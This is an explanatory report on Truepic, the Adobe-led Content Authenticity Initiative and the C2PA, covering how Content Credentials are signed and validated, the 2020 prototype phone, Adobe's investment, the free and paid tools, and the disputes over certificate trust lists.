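# Truepic and the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative

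## Truepic, the CAI and the C2PA: who does what

Truepic, a San Diego company, makes software for taking photos and videos whose origin other people can check later. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a membership community, led by the software company Adobe, that promotes records of origin and publishes free tools for making and reading them. The two have worked together since 2020, the year of a CAI white paper and a prototype phone that signed its own pictures. Both depend on a technical standard from a separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe and Truepic helped found in 2021. "Provenance" here means what device or program made a file, when, and what edits followed.

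### The company, the community and the standards body

Truepic was founded in 2015, according to Built In Seattle's company profile, *Truepic*, or in 2016, according to the chipmaker Qualcomm (2024), whose technology Truepic's software uses. The profile lists about 50 employees. Truepic sells Truepic Vision, an online service that replaces visits by an inspector. A lender or insurer sends a request, the customer photographs the house, car or machine through Truepic's app, and staff review the result. Truepic also sells a supported version of the C2PA's technology to companies that want to build signing into their own products.

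Truepic's home page, *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions*, markets Vision for insurance, car warranties, business and construction lending, equipment finance and product recalls. It lists Ford, Equifax and Dun & Bradstreet among the organisations that trust Truepic, and reports more than 100 million verified photos and videos. A Ford manager credits Vision with cutting on-site inspections by 24 percent. These are marketing claims, but they show which industries the customers come from. In January 2026, Truepic (2026) described its field as "Visual Risk Intelligence", a phrase suited more to underwriters than to newsrooms.

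Adobe announced the CAI in November 2019 with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) gave its purpose as developing "an industry standard for digital content attribution". Creators would be able to put their names to their work and show how far someone had altered it. The CAI's *5,000 members* (2025) reported that membership reached 4,000 in late 2024 and 5,000 eight months later. Adobe Research (2026) put it at more than 6,000 in August 2026.

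In February 2021 Adobe, the chip companies Arm and Intel, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic set up the C2PA to take over writing the standard from the CAI. According to its founding release (C2PA, 2021), the new body combined the technical work of the CAI and Project Origin, a Microsoft and BBC scheme for tracing news. Those two groups would continue with "adoption, prototyping and education" among their own members. Truepic sells provenance technology, and its chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, made the strong claim that provenance was the only viable long-term way to restore trust in online media.

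The CAI's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) described the C2PA as an independent organisation. It said the CAI's job was to connect members, create open-source resources and build products on top of the specification. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, summarises the roles: "C2PA writes the standard, CAI promotes it and builds tools for it."

Even people close to the work confuse the CAI with the C2PA. An Adobe Research article credits the C2PA with developing the standard, but later calls it a standard "established by the CAI". The confusion is partly understandable, because Adobe leads the CAI and helps govern the C2PA, and the C2PA's specification still lists the CAI as a source of scenarios and requirements.

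### A free membership and a seat with a vote

Anyone can join the CAI for free, as an individual or on behalf of a company. Under the terms in the CAI's *Membership*, members see materials before the public does and can attend quarterly members-only meetings. The CAI's *Our members* also lists support with prototypes. In return, members accept a code of conduct, agree that nothing they disclose to the CAI is confidential, and let the CAI display their names and logos. The terms neither require members to adopt Content Credentials nor give them a vote. A count of 6,000 members therefore measures interest and is weak evidence of how many organisations sign their files.

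Truepic has a seat on the C2PA's steering committee, which admits members by invitation. The C2PA (2025) set the price of a seat at $27,000, on top of a separate membership of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that houses the project. General members paid $5,000 and contributors paid nothing. General members can propose and vote on technical work, but only the steering committee manages the C2PA's money and legal affairs and approves specifications for publication.

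The membership agreement, which the Joint Development Foundation supplies as the C2PA's legal parent, names Truepic among the six initial steering members. It sets these rules:

- Each steering member has one vote, however many people it sends.
- The committee tries for consensus. Failing that, a decision needs three quarters of the members that attended at least half of the last four meetings.
- By the same majority, the other members can reduce a steering member to general membership at the end of its yearly term.
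- Companies that join the technical working group agree to license patents essential to the standard free of royalties, unless they give written notice of an exclusion before the committee adopts the text.

Truepic still held its committee seat in July 2026. The IPTC listed it on the committee on 8 July. The C2PA (2026) announced TikTok's promotion to the committee on 27 July, and C2PA's *Membership* lists both companies. The eleven members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Of the founders, Arm is now a general member and Intel a contributor. Truepic has about 50 people but the same vote as Google. If all eleven members are eligible to vote, a decision needs nine votes and three members can block it, so Adobe and Truepic could not stop a proposal by themselves.

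Companies can build on the standard without either kind of membership and without paying licence fees, according to C2PA's *FAQs*.

### How Content Credentials work

"Content Credentials" is the public name for signed records that follow the C2PA specification. Each record is technically called a manifest. The C2PA explains the steps using a photograph as an example, roughly as follows.

1. When someone takes the picture, the software in the camera or phone writes down a set of statements about it, which the specification calls assertions. They might cover the device, the location and a thumbnail. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created", and a binding to the file, as the C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper answering common questions.

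2. To make that binding, the software runs the protected part of the file through a hash function, a calculation that reduces any amount of data to a short number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number. The slightest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches. The software stores the number in the manifest.

3. The software then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this claim. The signature does not hide or lock the picture.

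4. A public key by itself is anonymous, so the manifest also carries a signing certificate, a digital document that ties the key to a named product or organisation. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate and vouches for its holder. Most careful signers add a time-stamp from an outside service, which proves that the signature dates from before the certificate ran out. Without one, the manifest stops passing checks when the certificate expires.

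5. Later, someone opens the file in a validator, a program that reads the manifest. It checks the signature with the public key, compares the assertions with the claim, hashes the file afresh and compares the result with the stored number. Finally it traces the certificate back to the CA that issued it and looks for that CA on a trust list.

The manifest is usually stored inside the image file, though the CAI's *Getting started with Content Credentials* also allows for a separate file beside it or a copy on a server.

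The official C2PA trust list contains approved certificate authorities, not individual photographers or newspapers. These authorities issue a certificate to a product only after the C2PA has evaluated it, and the certificate records the level of scrutiny the product passed. Before this list, validators relied on an interim list of known certificates, which the C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Whether a signer is "known" therefore depends partly on which list the validator uses.

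### One changed pixel

Suppose a policyholder photographs a dented car door with an app that signs the file, and sends it to an insurer, who checks it with the CAI's software. The signature passes verification, the assertions match the claim, the new hash equals the stored one, and the app's certificate traces back to a CA on the C2PA trust list. The software therefore reports the file as Trusted, rather than Valid or Invalid. The CAI's *Validating manifests* describes these three results and lists the error codes.

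Now someone opens the photo in an editor that ignores Content Credentials but leaves the manifest in place, makes one grey pixel slightly darker, and saves it. When the insurer checks again, the signature on the claim is still valid because the claim hasn't changed, and the certificate still leads to a listed CA. But the image's new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the validator reports `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` and the verdict is Invalid. Painting out a dent would produce the same code, because the mismatch doesn't show what changed or why. The IPTC notes that the tools cannot distinguish a malicious edit from an innocent one.

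A forger could try to repair the record. If they replace the stored hash with the new one, that assertion no longer matches the claim, which triggers a different error. Correcting the claim as well breaks the signature, because the forger lacks the private key. The forger can sign everything again with their own key, so that every hash matches and the signature verifies. But they still lack a certificate from a CA on the list, so the validator reports `signingCredential.untrusted` and the verdict gets no higher than Valid. Inspect, the checking tool in Adobe's Content Authenticity web app, labels such a signer "Unrecognized", according to the CAI's *Using the inspect tool on Adobe Content Authenticity (Beta)*. The forger can instead delete the manifest, in which case Inspect reports that the file has no Content Credential.

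If an honest editor changes the same pixel in software that supports the standard, the program leaves the original claim unchanged and writes a new manifest that records the edit, refers to the original photo as its source and carries a new signature. If the program's certificate leads to a listed CA, the altered picture is Trusted too.

### Intact, signed by a known signer, true

A file is intact if it still matches what the signer signed. Its signer is known if the signing certificate traces back to a certificate authority on the validator's list. The forger's re-signed photo is intact, but its signer is unknown. The photo with the darker pixel has a known signer's signature but was changed after signing, so it is not intact.

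No step in the process tests whether the picture is true. The policyholder could use the approved app to photograph a neighbour's dented door, or a good print of one. The photo would be Trusted, but the insurance claim would be false. The CAI tells developers that validation does not prove that the depicted content, or every assertion, is true or complete. The C2PA likewise disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is "true". Identifying the signer does not necessarily identify the photographer either, because the certificate may name an app, a device or a company.

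According to Truepic, its capture software confirms that a device is correctly configured before authorising it to sign, and Vision, its inspection product, also checks time and place and flags signs of manipulation for a reviewer. These checks make it harder to pass off a false picture as genuine, but they cannot establish who owns the object pictured.

The CAI and the IPTC disagree somewhat about files with no credentials. The CAI holds that missing credentials do not by themselves suggest that content is false. The IPTC hopes that their absence will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. The CAI's position is stronger for now because many platforms strip this data on upload, as Adobe Research acknowledges, so a true photograph can lose its credentials simply by being posted.

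### The division of labour

The roles partly overlap. Truepic sells capture software, including Truepic Lens, a kit that other companies build into their own apps. The free collection in the CAI's *Open-source tools for content authenticity and provenance* includes a prototype Android app that also captures and signs content. Camera and phone makers supply their own signing software. Certificates come from commercial certificate authorities such as DigiCert, whose roots are on the official list according to its *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*. Truepic has also run a certificate authority.

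The checking sites use different lists. The CAI built the public website Verify, which both the CAI and the C2PA now call the C2PA Verify tool. In early 2026 Verify still used the interim list, according to the CAI's *Trust lists*, while Inspect used the C2PA trust list. The IPTC launched its own site with the BBC's help. IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool* describes how that site checks signatures against a list of verified news publishers.

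| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | The C2PA, with Adobe and Truepic both on its steering committee |
| Supplies capture software | Truepic; camera and phone makers such as Leica, Sony and Google |
| Supplies free tools | The CAI |
| Issues signing certificates | CAs such as DigiCert; Truepic has also run one |
| Runs the checking sites | Verify: built by the CAI, now under the C2PA's name; Inspect: Adobe; Origin Verify: the IPTC |

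## The 2020 white paper and the first camera-to-screen demonstration

Truepic was not one of the CAI's founders. Adobe, Twitter and The New York Times Company launched the initiative in November 2019. Axios's *Adobe, Twitter, NYT launch effort to fight deepfakes* (2019) mentioned Truepic separately, as a startup trying to secure pictures "from the moment a photo or video is captured". Truepic may have been among the 59 organisations that met for the first CAI summit in January 2020, according to the CAI's *CAI Symposium 2023* (2023). But the earliest dated evidence that it took part in the initiative is from 3 August 2020, when the CAI published its white paper.

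In *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper*, published that day, WITNESS named Truepic as a fellow member of the working group behind the paper. WITNESS is a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence. In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, Andy Parsons, the CAI's director, listed all eleven authors, including Sherif Hanna of Truepic, and all eleven contributors, including Hanna's colleague Thomas Zeng. Nine of the 22 were from Adobe. Parsons wrote that the collaborators had worked for nine months, so Truepic probably joined well before August, but the credits don't show when it joined or which parts Hanna wrote. Hanna had earlier worked at Qualcomm, according to the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, and Qualcomm soon became the third partner.

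### Assertions and claims

*The Content Authenticity Initiative*, the white paper by Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, introduced the two-layer structure that Content Credentials still use. It uses "actors" to mean the people, devices and programs that do something to a file. Each actor makes assertions, such as the time or a list of edits, and signs a claim that covers both the assertions and the picture.

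Each later actor adds its own claim, which refers to the one before. A phone might create the first claim, with the time and place. Photoshop adds the second when someone crops the picture, and a newspaper's publishing system adds the third. A reader can trace the published version back to the original.

Keeping assertions separate from the claim also helps with privacy. Suppose an activist films an abuse and the phone records the location. Before publishing, the activist's editing software can remove the location assertion and note the removal in a new claim. Readers can see that a location is missing, but not what it was. Parsons listed other kinds of assertion, including copyright, thumbnails and fact-checkers' reviews, in *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, a set of slides from October 2020.

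The signer would usually be a product or an organisation. Rosenthol and colleagues gave "Truepic Camera", Adobe Photoshop and the BBC as examples, each signing on behalf of whoever was using it. A photographer who wanted credit by name could add an identity assertion, while everyone else could stay anonymous.

The white paper acknowledged two attacks that the basic design does not stop. Anyone can strip all the CAI data from a picture and add new claims naming themselves as its creator. Anyone can also point an approved camera at a screen or a print, a trick known as the "analog hole", and get a genuine signature on a picture of a picture. For the first attack, the paper suggested trusted time-stamps, because if two identical pictures have different histories, the one with the earlier time-stamp is more likely to be authentic. For the second, it suggested a depth map, a record of how far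 away each part of the scene is. Ten weeks later, Truepic announced a phone that made depth maps.

### Foresight, the prototype phone

Android Police (2020) carried Truepic's 15 October 2020 press release about the new system, called Foresight. Truepic had built Foresight into a Qualcomm Snapdragon 865 reference design, a sample phone that shows manufacturers how to use the chip. Customers couldn't buy the phone.

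Foresight had four components:

- a small program for the chip's trusted execution environment, the protected area described below;
- middleware, which connected that program to the Android operating system;
- an online certificate authority, run by Truepic;
- a modified version of the phone's own camera app, with a new "Secure" mode.

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that runs separately from the main operating system. Ordinary apps cannot read its memory or change its programs, so malware that takes over the camera app should be unable to copy a signing key held there. But the malware could try to swap the picture before the signing program received it. Truepic therefore also relied on a path through Qualcomm's image processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a photograph. Qualcomm had designed that path to resist tampering with the image data.

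When the user pressed the button in Secure mode, the phone sealed the pixels, the date and time, the location and a 3D depth map into the file. These aren't equally reliable. Rosenthol and colleagues had warned that time and location depend on outside signals, such as a clock or GPS, so a location can be wrong even if the seal is intact. The depth map can help detect a photographed screen because a monitor is almost flat, while a real room has near and far parts. Truepic gave no figures for how often this would work.

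Truepic also said that Foresight did not need to identify the user or the individual phone. This fitted the white paper's approach to anonymity, although the release mentioned only "emerging open standards", not the CAI. Adobe made the link public five days later in *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance*, which named Truepic and Qualcomm among the company's collaborators and previewed the Photoshop feature that the demonstration would need.

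### One photograph, from the studio to the Verify page

The demonstration began in New York on 15 November 2020. The photojournalist Sara Naomi Lewkowicz, whose work has appeared in *Time* and *National Geographic*, photographed Maresa D'Amore-Morrison, a dancer returning to the studio after eight months at home. The file name of the first picture in the CAI's *Secure Mode Enabled* contains "20201115_100701", which looks like that date and a time of 10:07 a.m.

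Lewkowicz took the photo in secure mode on a prototype phone. Truepic supplied the capture software, and Qualcomm supplied the hardware it ran on. The CAI didn't specify the phone's chip. It may have been the Snapdragon 865 from Truepic's October announcement, or an early version of its successor, the 888.

The picture then went through Photoshop, where Adobe's test feature recorded the edits and could also attach an author's name. Foresight's list of sealed data did not include a name, so Lewkowicz's was probably added at this stage. If so, the phone's hardware protected the picture's time and place, but the credit to her depended on Adobe's software.

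Finally, the CAI published the picture on its website with a small "i" in a circle. Readers who clicked the icon could see who took the photo, where, when and with which device, and which Photoshop tools were used on it. A "View more" button led to an early version of Verify, where they could compare the edited picture with previous ones. The page also displayed the capture device's signature, as the photography entrepreneur Paul Melcher pointed out in PetaPixel's *Fixing Our Trust in Content*.

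The CAI presented the result at an online event on 8 December and, in *Restoring Trust in the Age of (Dis)Information* (2020), called the photos the first from an end-to-end system built to its standards. Starling Lab, a Stanford project that helped draft the white paper, describes its own early test with Adobe's private version of Photoshop in almost the same words. Truepic and Qualcomm's contribution, signing inside the phone's hardware, matters more than which test came first. The demonstration also showed that software from different companies could work on one record. Truepic's software signed the original, Adobe's added the edits, and the CAI's page displayed both.

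### What the demonstration left unproven

Everyone involved wanted the demonstration to succeed. The CAI's page shows no one trying to fool the phone, strip the data or pass off a photographed print as a real scene.

The demonstration also involved fewer steps than the white paper's example, in which a photojournalist sends a signed photo to a newspaper and an editor checks its history before making further changes. The newspaper's website displays the record. A social network then crops and compresses the photo but keeps the record attached and adds its own changes to it. The Lewkowicz pictures went from Photoshop to the CAI's own site, so they tested none of those later steps. Melcher noted that Twitter and The New York Times, although co-founders, were not yet using the system. Keeping the record attached as a photo is published and shared was the harder part of the problem, and platforms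 that remove provenance data are still an obstacle.

The white paper's largest gap was that it did not settle who would decide which cameras to trust. Rosenthol and colleagues proposed that CAI members keep a list of acceptable certificates, like those in web browsers, but left its governance "outside the scope of this paper". WITNESS, although a co-author, objected to how much this left open. It wanted the list to include open-source and non-commercial projects from around the world, and said there was still no way to audit CAI-compliant tools independently.

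Rosenthol and colleagues expected some activists to use free capture tools such as ProofMode. WITNESS was concerned that if the companies behind the list made joining it expensive, a well-funded company's photos could count as trusted while an activist's equally authentic video did not.

No list of trusted certificates existed when Lewkowicz took her pictures. Melcher wrote that a consortium would have to vet the phone's signature before anyone could accept it as trusted, and that nobody had set one up yet. Parsons's October slides described the work of founding one as "currently underway". Foresight came with Truepic's own certificate authority. If the prototype used it, Truepic was vouching for its own camera software, which was reasonable for a prototype but gave readers of the Verify page no independent reason to trust the device. The C2PA was formed two months after the event, and the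 CAI later kept a temporary list of known certificates.

### From Snapdragon 888 to phones on sale

In *Secure Mode Enabled*, the CAI promised that the technology would "soon be in the hands of consumers" through Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888. Between 2020 and 2025, Truepic's technology featured in announcements about four Qualcomm chips, two of them later than the 888:

| Date | Chip | What the companies announced | Standard named |
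|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Snapdragon 865 | A prototype phone with Foresight | "Emerging open standards" |
| December 2020 | Snapdragon 888 | A chip that can capture sealed photos | CAI |
| October 2023 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | A showing of signed photos and AI images | C2PA |
| September 2025 | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Truepic's signing library supplied with the chip | C2PA |

Qualcomm (2020) said that the 888 "can capture" sealed photos that complied with the CAI standard, and expected phones with the chip in the first quarter of 2021. Its product brief went further, calling the 888 "the world's first camera compliant with the Content Authenticity Initiative". That claim was premature, because the standard was still a draft and Adobe had described its own Photoshop feature as using "an early version". Besides the chip, Foresight had needed a modified camera app and extra software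 in Android, which a phone manufacturer would have to choose to include. In January 2022, Biometric Update still described native signing on Qualcomm phones as something Truepic was working towards.

On 24 October 2023, Qualcomm demonstrated Truepic's technology on stage with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. The phone could now sign AI-generated images as well as photographs, and Truepic (2023) said that the AI images could carry the label by default. For real photographs, users, phone makers and app makers would all have to opt in. Axios identified this opt-in requirement as the weakness of the approach in *The fight against deepfakes expands to hardware*. Alex Katouzian, the Qualcomm executive who had helped launch the 888, told Axios that he expected camera apps to adopt the technology in the coming years, a much more cautious forecast than "soon".

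A year later Qualcomm said its work with Truepic was "giving more Android phones these protections", but it still described Truepic as focused on getting its technology into flagship phones.

On 24 September 2025 Truepic (2025) announced that the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 would come with its library for signing and reading Content Credentials, so manufacturers no longer need to obtain and integrate that code separately. Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, said this would bring Content Credentials to "billions of devices worldwide". But phone makers and app developers still have to choose to offer signing, and Truepic did not name any that had agreed to.

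Phones with this chip are on sale. Gizmochina (2026) lists several, including the Xiaomi 17 and the OnePlus 15, which went on sale in October 2025. The specifications it gives cover screens, batteries and cameras but do not mention signing, though such a short list could easily leave it out. Neither the chip nor Truepic's announcement establishes that a buyer can take a signed photo with the phone's ordinary camera app. On this evidence, the consumer product that the CAI promised in 2020 remains unconfirmed.

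Truepic presented the 2023 and 2025 work as joint projects with Qualcomm under the C2PA standard, and neither announcement mentioned the CAI. The projects are technical successors to the 2020 prototype, but they are weak evidence that Truepic and the CAI kept collaborating. Ahn Se-jun (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 reported that by September 2026 Qualcomm was presenting C2PA support for photos, video and audio as a feature of its own image processor. The report does not mention Truepic.

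Google eventually gave consumers a phone that signs its pictures. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the Pixel 10 range was the first to include Content Credentials in every photo from its built-in camera app. The second author's name, Sherif Hanna, also appears on the 2020 white paper. The CAI's *Raising the bar for trust* recognised the Pixel 10 as the first device to meet the C2PA's strictest requirements for secure capture. Google controls both the phone and the camera app, so it didn't have to get separate companies to agree.

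Apple has since taken a different route with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign it in Apple's name. Developers discussing it online soon asked what would happen if someone photographed a screen, an attack that the CAI's 2020 white paper had also left unsolved.

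## 2021 to 2024: Adobe's investment and Truepic files in the Verify tool

Ten months after Sara Naomi Lewkowicz took her pictures with the prototype phone, Adobe bought a stake in Truepic, which made the phone's camera software. On 14 September 2021 Truepic (2021) announced that it had raised $26 million in a Series B round, in which a company that is past its first products sells shares to investors to fund its growth. M12, Microsoft's venture fund, led the round, and Adobe, the Sony Innovation Fund, Hearst Ventures and individuals from Stone Point Capital also invested.

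In *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio*, Wu (2021) listed Adobe among the new investors and said he would join Truepic's board on M12's behalf. Neither announcement mentioned a board seat for Adobe or broke down the $26 million by investor, so the size of Adobe's stake cannot be determined from them.

Will Allen, a vice president of product at Adobe, linked the investment to the companies' joint work. He said their shared aims had led to "powerful partnerships" on the CAI and the C2PA, and called Truepic's technology "critical in our ability to enable digital image provenance". Investors usually praise a company in its funding announcement, but the 2020 demonstration partly supports his statement, since Adobe had supplied the editing software and needed another company's camera.

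Adobe was now Truepic's part-owner as well as its partner, and so had a financial interest in its sales. In 2021 this had little bearing on the CAI. Truepic had more than 100 business customers, in fields such as insurance, banking and car sales, and its revenue had grown by over 300 percent in 2020. Adobe's double role became more awkward in 2023, when the CAI started keeping a list of signers that Verify would recognise.

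### Free tools and paid tools

Truepic (2022) launched Lens, its capture kit for iPhone and Android apps, in January 2022. Every photo taken with it would conform to the C2PA specification. Five months later the CAI released three free tools, which Parsons, in *CAI Releases Suite of Open-Source Tools to Advance Digital Content Provenance*, described:

- a library in the programming language Rust, for building programs that create and check Content Credentials;
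- C2PA Tool, which does the same jobs through typed commands;
- a JavaScript kit for displaying Content Credentials on web pages.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA Rust SDK*, Adobe and other contributors wrote the Rust library, which covered only part of version 1.2 of the specification. The CAI has since added libraries for Python, C++ and mobile apps, though it warns that the mobile libraries may have bugs and missing features.

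Truepic had the most to sell in mobile capture. Truepic's *Authentic Mobile Camera* explains that Lens tests the phone's security and location independently, and replaces each device's keys and certificates every day. If a phone used the same certificate for years, anyone could use that certificate to link all of the owner's photos. Daily replacement prevents this and lets Truepic cancel one phone's certificate without affecting the others.

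For servers, Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit* offers a command-line program that can, for example, sign AI-generated images as a model produces them. Truepic includes certificates and time-stamps in the price of its signing products.

| Job | The CAI's tools | Truepic's products |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A prototype Android app, added later | Lens, under a paid licence |
| Signing | Rust library and C2PA Tool, free and open source | Command-line program and mobile kits, paid |
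| Certificates | Test certificates for developers | Truepic's own certificate authority, paid |
| Display | JavaScript library, free and open source | Display library, free but closed source |
| Help | Documentation and a developer community | Dedicated support staff |

Truepic has compared its product range with Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a version of the free Linux operating system that Red Hat sells to companies that want tested software, security fixes and technical support. Truepic likewise offers a named account representative and help with installation, and argues that online advice from other developers is not enough "for moments critical to your operations".

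The comparison with Red Hat describes Truepic's business well but not its software. Red Hat builds its product from Linux's open-source code, whereas Lens does not use the CAI's Rust library. Truepic wrote its own C2PA library and supplies it only as a binary, so customers cannot read the source code. The two libraries implement the same specification with different code, so a bug fix in one does not help users of the other.

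Truepic's tools complemented the CAI's best by supplying certificates. The CAI's software does not let developers sign with certificates they issued themselves, and its test certificates do not identify anyone. A company that built its whole signing system from free code would therefore still need to get a certificate elsewhere, and Truepic sold them. Truepic's *Sign Content Credentials at scale* says that approved customers can use its certificates in open-source projects or in their own software.

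Truepic and the CAI compete more directly over software for displaying credentials. Truepic released a free display library in April 2023, and Hurst (2024) wrote in *Truepic Enterprise C2PA Display* that the company had built it on its own code "rather than CAI's open-source" to keep up with changes to the standard. Giving the library away makes commercial sense because a website that displays credentials has a reason to start signing its pictures, a service Truepic charges for. Truepic's *Content Credentials Display* still recommends the CAI's library to anyone who wants open source.

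Truepic also claimed an advantage in video. Its *Preserve media authenticity at every step* said that open-source C2PA software could not sign streaming files, which players receive in short segments. This criticism was fair for earlier versions of the CAI's command-line tool. The documentation for *c2patool 0.9.6* listed fragmented MP4, a common streaming format, as "not yet supported". The claim is now out of date, because the CAI's *Using C2PA Tool* includes a command for adding a manifest to fragmented files. Truepic may still have the more complete streaming product.

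### What Verify showed

Verify at first had no list of known signers. In December 2023, Neal Krawetz, who runs the photo-analysis site FotoForensics, told the leaders of the C2PA and the CAI how to make forgeries with a home-made certificate. Krawetz (2024) recounts in *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* that the Verify website then began to label such files as coming from an "unknown source". On 19 December the CAI announced on the chat service Discord that Verify was using a "known certificate" list, to stop people from imitating companies such as the camera maker Leica.

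The CAI published that list on 28 May 2024. It contained root certificates belonging to Adobe, Leica, Microsoft and Truepic, and individual certificates for nine other companies. The owner of a root certificate uses it to approve further certificates, and a validator that accepts the root also accepts every certificate properly issued beneath it.

Krawetz traced one such chain in a picture from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI held the signing certificate, named "Truepic Lens CLI in DALL-E". An intermediate Truepic authority had issued it, and Truepic's root had approved that authority. Verify didn't need an entry for OpenAI because Truepic's entry covered it. Truepic had also issued certificates to the BBC and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Adweek's *Truepic and SmartFrame partnership boosts transparency for global sports brands*, pictures from Six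 Nations Rugby and Manchester City also relied on Truepic's certificate authority, through the image-streaming company SmartFrame.

A visitor to Verify could get three main results:

- If the signer was on the list, or its chain led to a root on the list, Verify displayed the name of the certificate's owner and the time of signing.
- If the signer was unknown, Verify displayed a grey warning box. Krawetz thought it was easy to overlook.
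- If someone had changed the file after signing, Verify displayed a red warning and hid the provenance data.

Truepic advertised the absence of the grey box as a benefit of its certificates. Under the heading "Alert-free authenticity", Truepic's *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* explained that Verify warned people about untrusted certificate authorities, and added, "This alert is absent when your media is signed with Truepic certificates". It also said that a company building its own authority would face months of paperwork and "five to six figures of setup costs". Customers had to ask Truepic for the price of its certificates.

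The claim about the alert was accurate, but the promise beside it of "uncompromised credibility for your media" went too far. The alert depended only on whether the signer was on a list, not on whether the picture was misleading.

Krawetz also reproduced a way to bypass the warning, which someone he was not free to name had discovered. He made a picture with a false Nikon signature, and Verify flagged it as coming from an unknown source. He then uploaded it to Microsoft Designer, an online design program, and downloaded it without changing it. Designer added Microsoft's signature on top. Verify now named Microsoft as the signer and Nikon as the source, with no warning about either. It had apparently checked only the outer certificate against the list. Any listed signer that accepted uploads without checking their history could have removed the warning from a forgery in the same way, so the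 absence of a warning was poor evidence about anything that happened before the last signature.

### A Truepic video in the CAI's library

The C2PA publishes sample files for developers, including a seven-second video recorded on 12 February 2023 with Truepic's Vision camera app on a Google Pixel 5. Masaaki Ota, a freelance engineer, processed this video with the CAI's command-line tool, which uses the Rust library, in *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する* (2025). Ota wanted to show Japanese developers how to convert a video without losing its history.

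Truepic's manifest gives the model of the phone, the time, and coordinates in Rochester, New York, accurate to about 12 metres. It also contains readings of the phone's tilt and rotation, the magnetic field and the air pressure. Truepic devised its own format for those readings, but the CAI's library could still list them and check them for changes.

These checks passed:

- `claimSignature.validated`: the signature matches the claim.
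- `claimSignature.insideValidity`: the signing time falls within the certificate's period of validity.
- `timeStamp.validated`: the time-stamp matches the signature it came with.
- `assertion.hashedURI.match`: an assertion matches the hash recorded for it in the claim. All seven assertions passed.
- `assertion.bmffHash.match`: the video matches the hash that Truepic's software stored when it signed the file.

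The certificate had expired by October 2025, when Ota ran the test, and one check failed with `signingCredential.expired`. A time-stamp keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires only if the validator trusts the time-stamp's issuer. Truepic had issued this time-stamp itself, and the library marked it `timeStamp.untrusted`, which probably explains the failure. The library gave the same mark to a DigiCert time-stamp on Ota's own new signature, so the cause is more likely to be the tool's settings than a defect in Truepic's time-stamp.

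Ota also left the tool's optional trust setting off, so the tool never checked Truepic's certificate against a trust list. His results are good evidence that nobody altered the video after it was signed, but they can't establish that the certificate naming Truepic really came from Truepic, which Verify's list was meant to check.

Ota then shrank the video to half its width and height and signed the new version with a test certificate. The library marked the result Valid and kept Truepic's manifest inside it as the record of the parent file. Someone who receives only the small version can still read where and when the Pixel recorded the original. But the small video no longer matches Truepic's hash, so they have to trust Ota that it shows the same scene.

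### Certificates for news publishers

The IPTC also ran a scheme that used both Truepic's certificates and the CAI's software to let publishers sign stories in their own names. The scheme began with Truepic as its certificate authority and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants. The German broadcaster WDR had joined by the time the IPTC launched the first phase in Amsterdam on 13 September 2024.

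Under the process described in IPTC (2024), a publisher applied to Truepic for a certificate, and the IPTC confirmed the publisher's identity. Organisations that the IPTC already knew well could use a faster procedure. The publisher then signed its own content, and the IPTC added the publisher's certificate to a public list. The IPTC said it would revoke a certificate if someone compromised the private key, but never for editorial reasons, so a publisher could print something false and stay on the list.

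Anyone can check the publishers' files with the CAI's free tools. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* gives the command, which includes `trust --allowed_list` and the name of the IPTC's certificate file. It also links to two stories with pictures signed by CBC. One picture passes the check, but the other has an older certificate that no longer validates.

The IPTC has built a web page that uses the CAI's JavaScript library to test each sample twice, once against the CAI's temporary list and once against the IPTC's own. The library checks the signer against whichever list it loads, so an intact file can pass both tests, one or neither. A BBC picture signed under a Truepic certificate could pass both, because the CAI listed Truepic's root and the IPTC listed the BBC. A file from a publisher with another issuer's certificate might pass only the IPTC test.

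Truepic has become less central to the scheme. The IPTC later added GlobalSign as a second certificate authority and began accepting any organisational certificate that complied with the C2PA's rules. That allowed Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to join. The change benefited publishers because their place on the list no longer depended on one supplier.

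### Who controlled the list

In the same post of 8 July 2024, Krawetz made a broader complaint that Verify used the CAI's list instead of web browsers' existing lists of trusted certificate authorities. Krawetz argued that this left validation "effectively controlled by a small group within Adobe/C2PA/CAI". The browsers' lists are drawn from the Common CA Database, which companies including Mozilla, Microsoft and Google manage under strict auditing rules.

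Krawetz had some evidence for this. FotoForensics had received more than 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures, and only one had a certificate chain that led to the browsers' list. That one came from Nikon, and it still failed because someone had edited the picture after signing. Developers had to email a request to get onto the CAI's list, and Krawetz could find no published criteria for approval. He had seen a handful of people ask on the CAI's Discord channel but had seen none succeed. Every company then on the list was a C2PA member.

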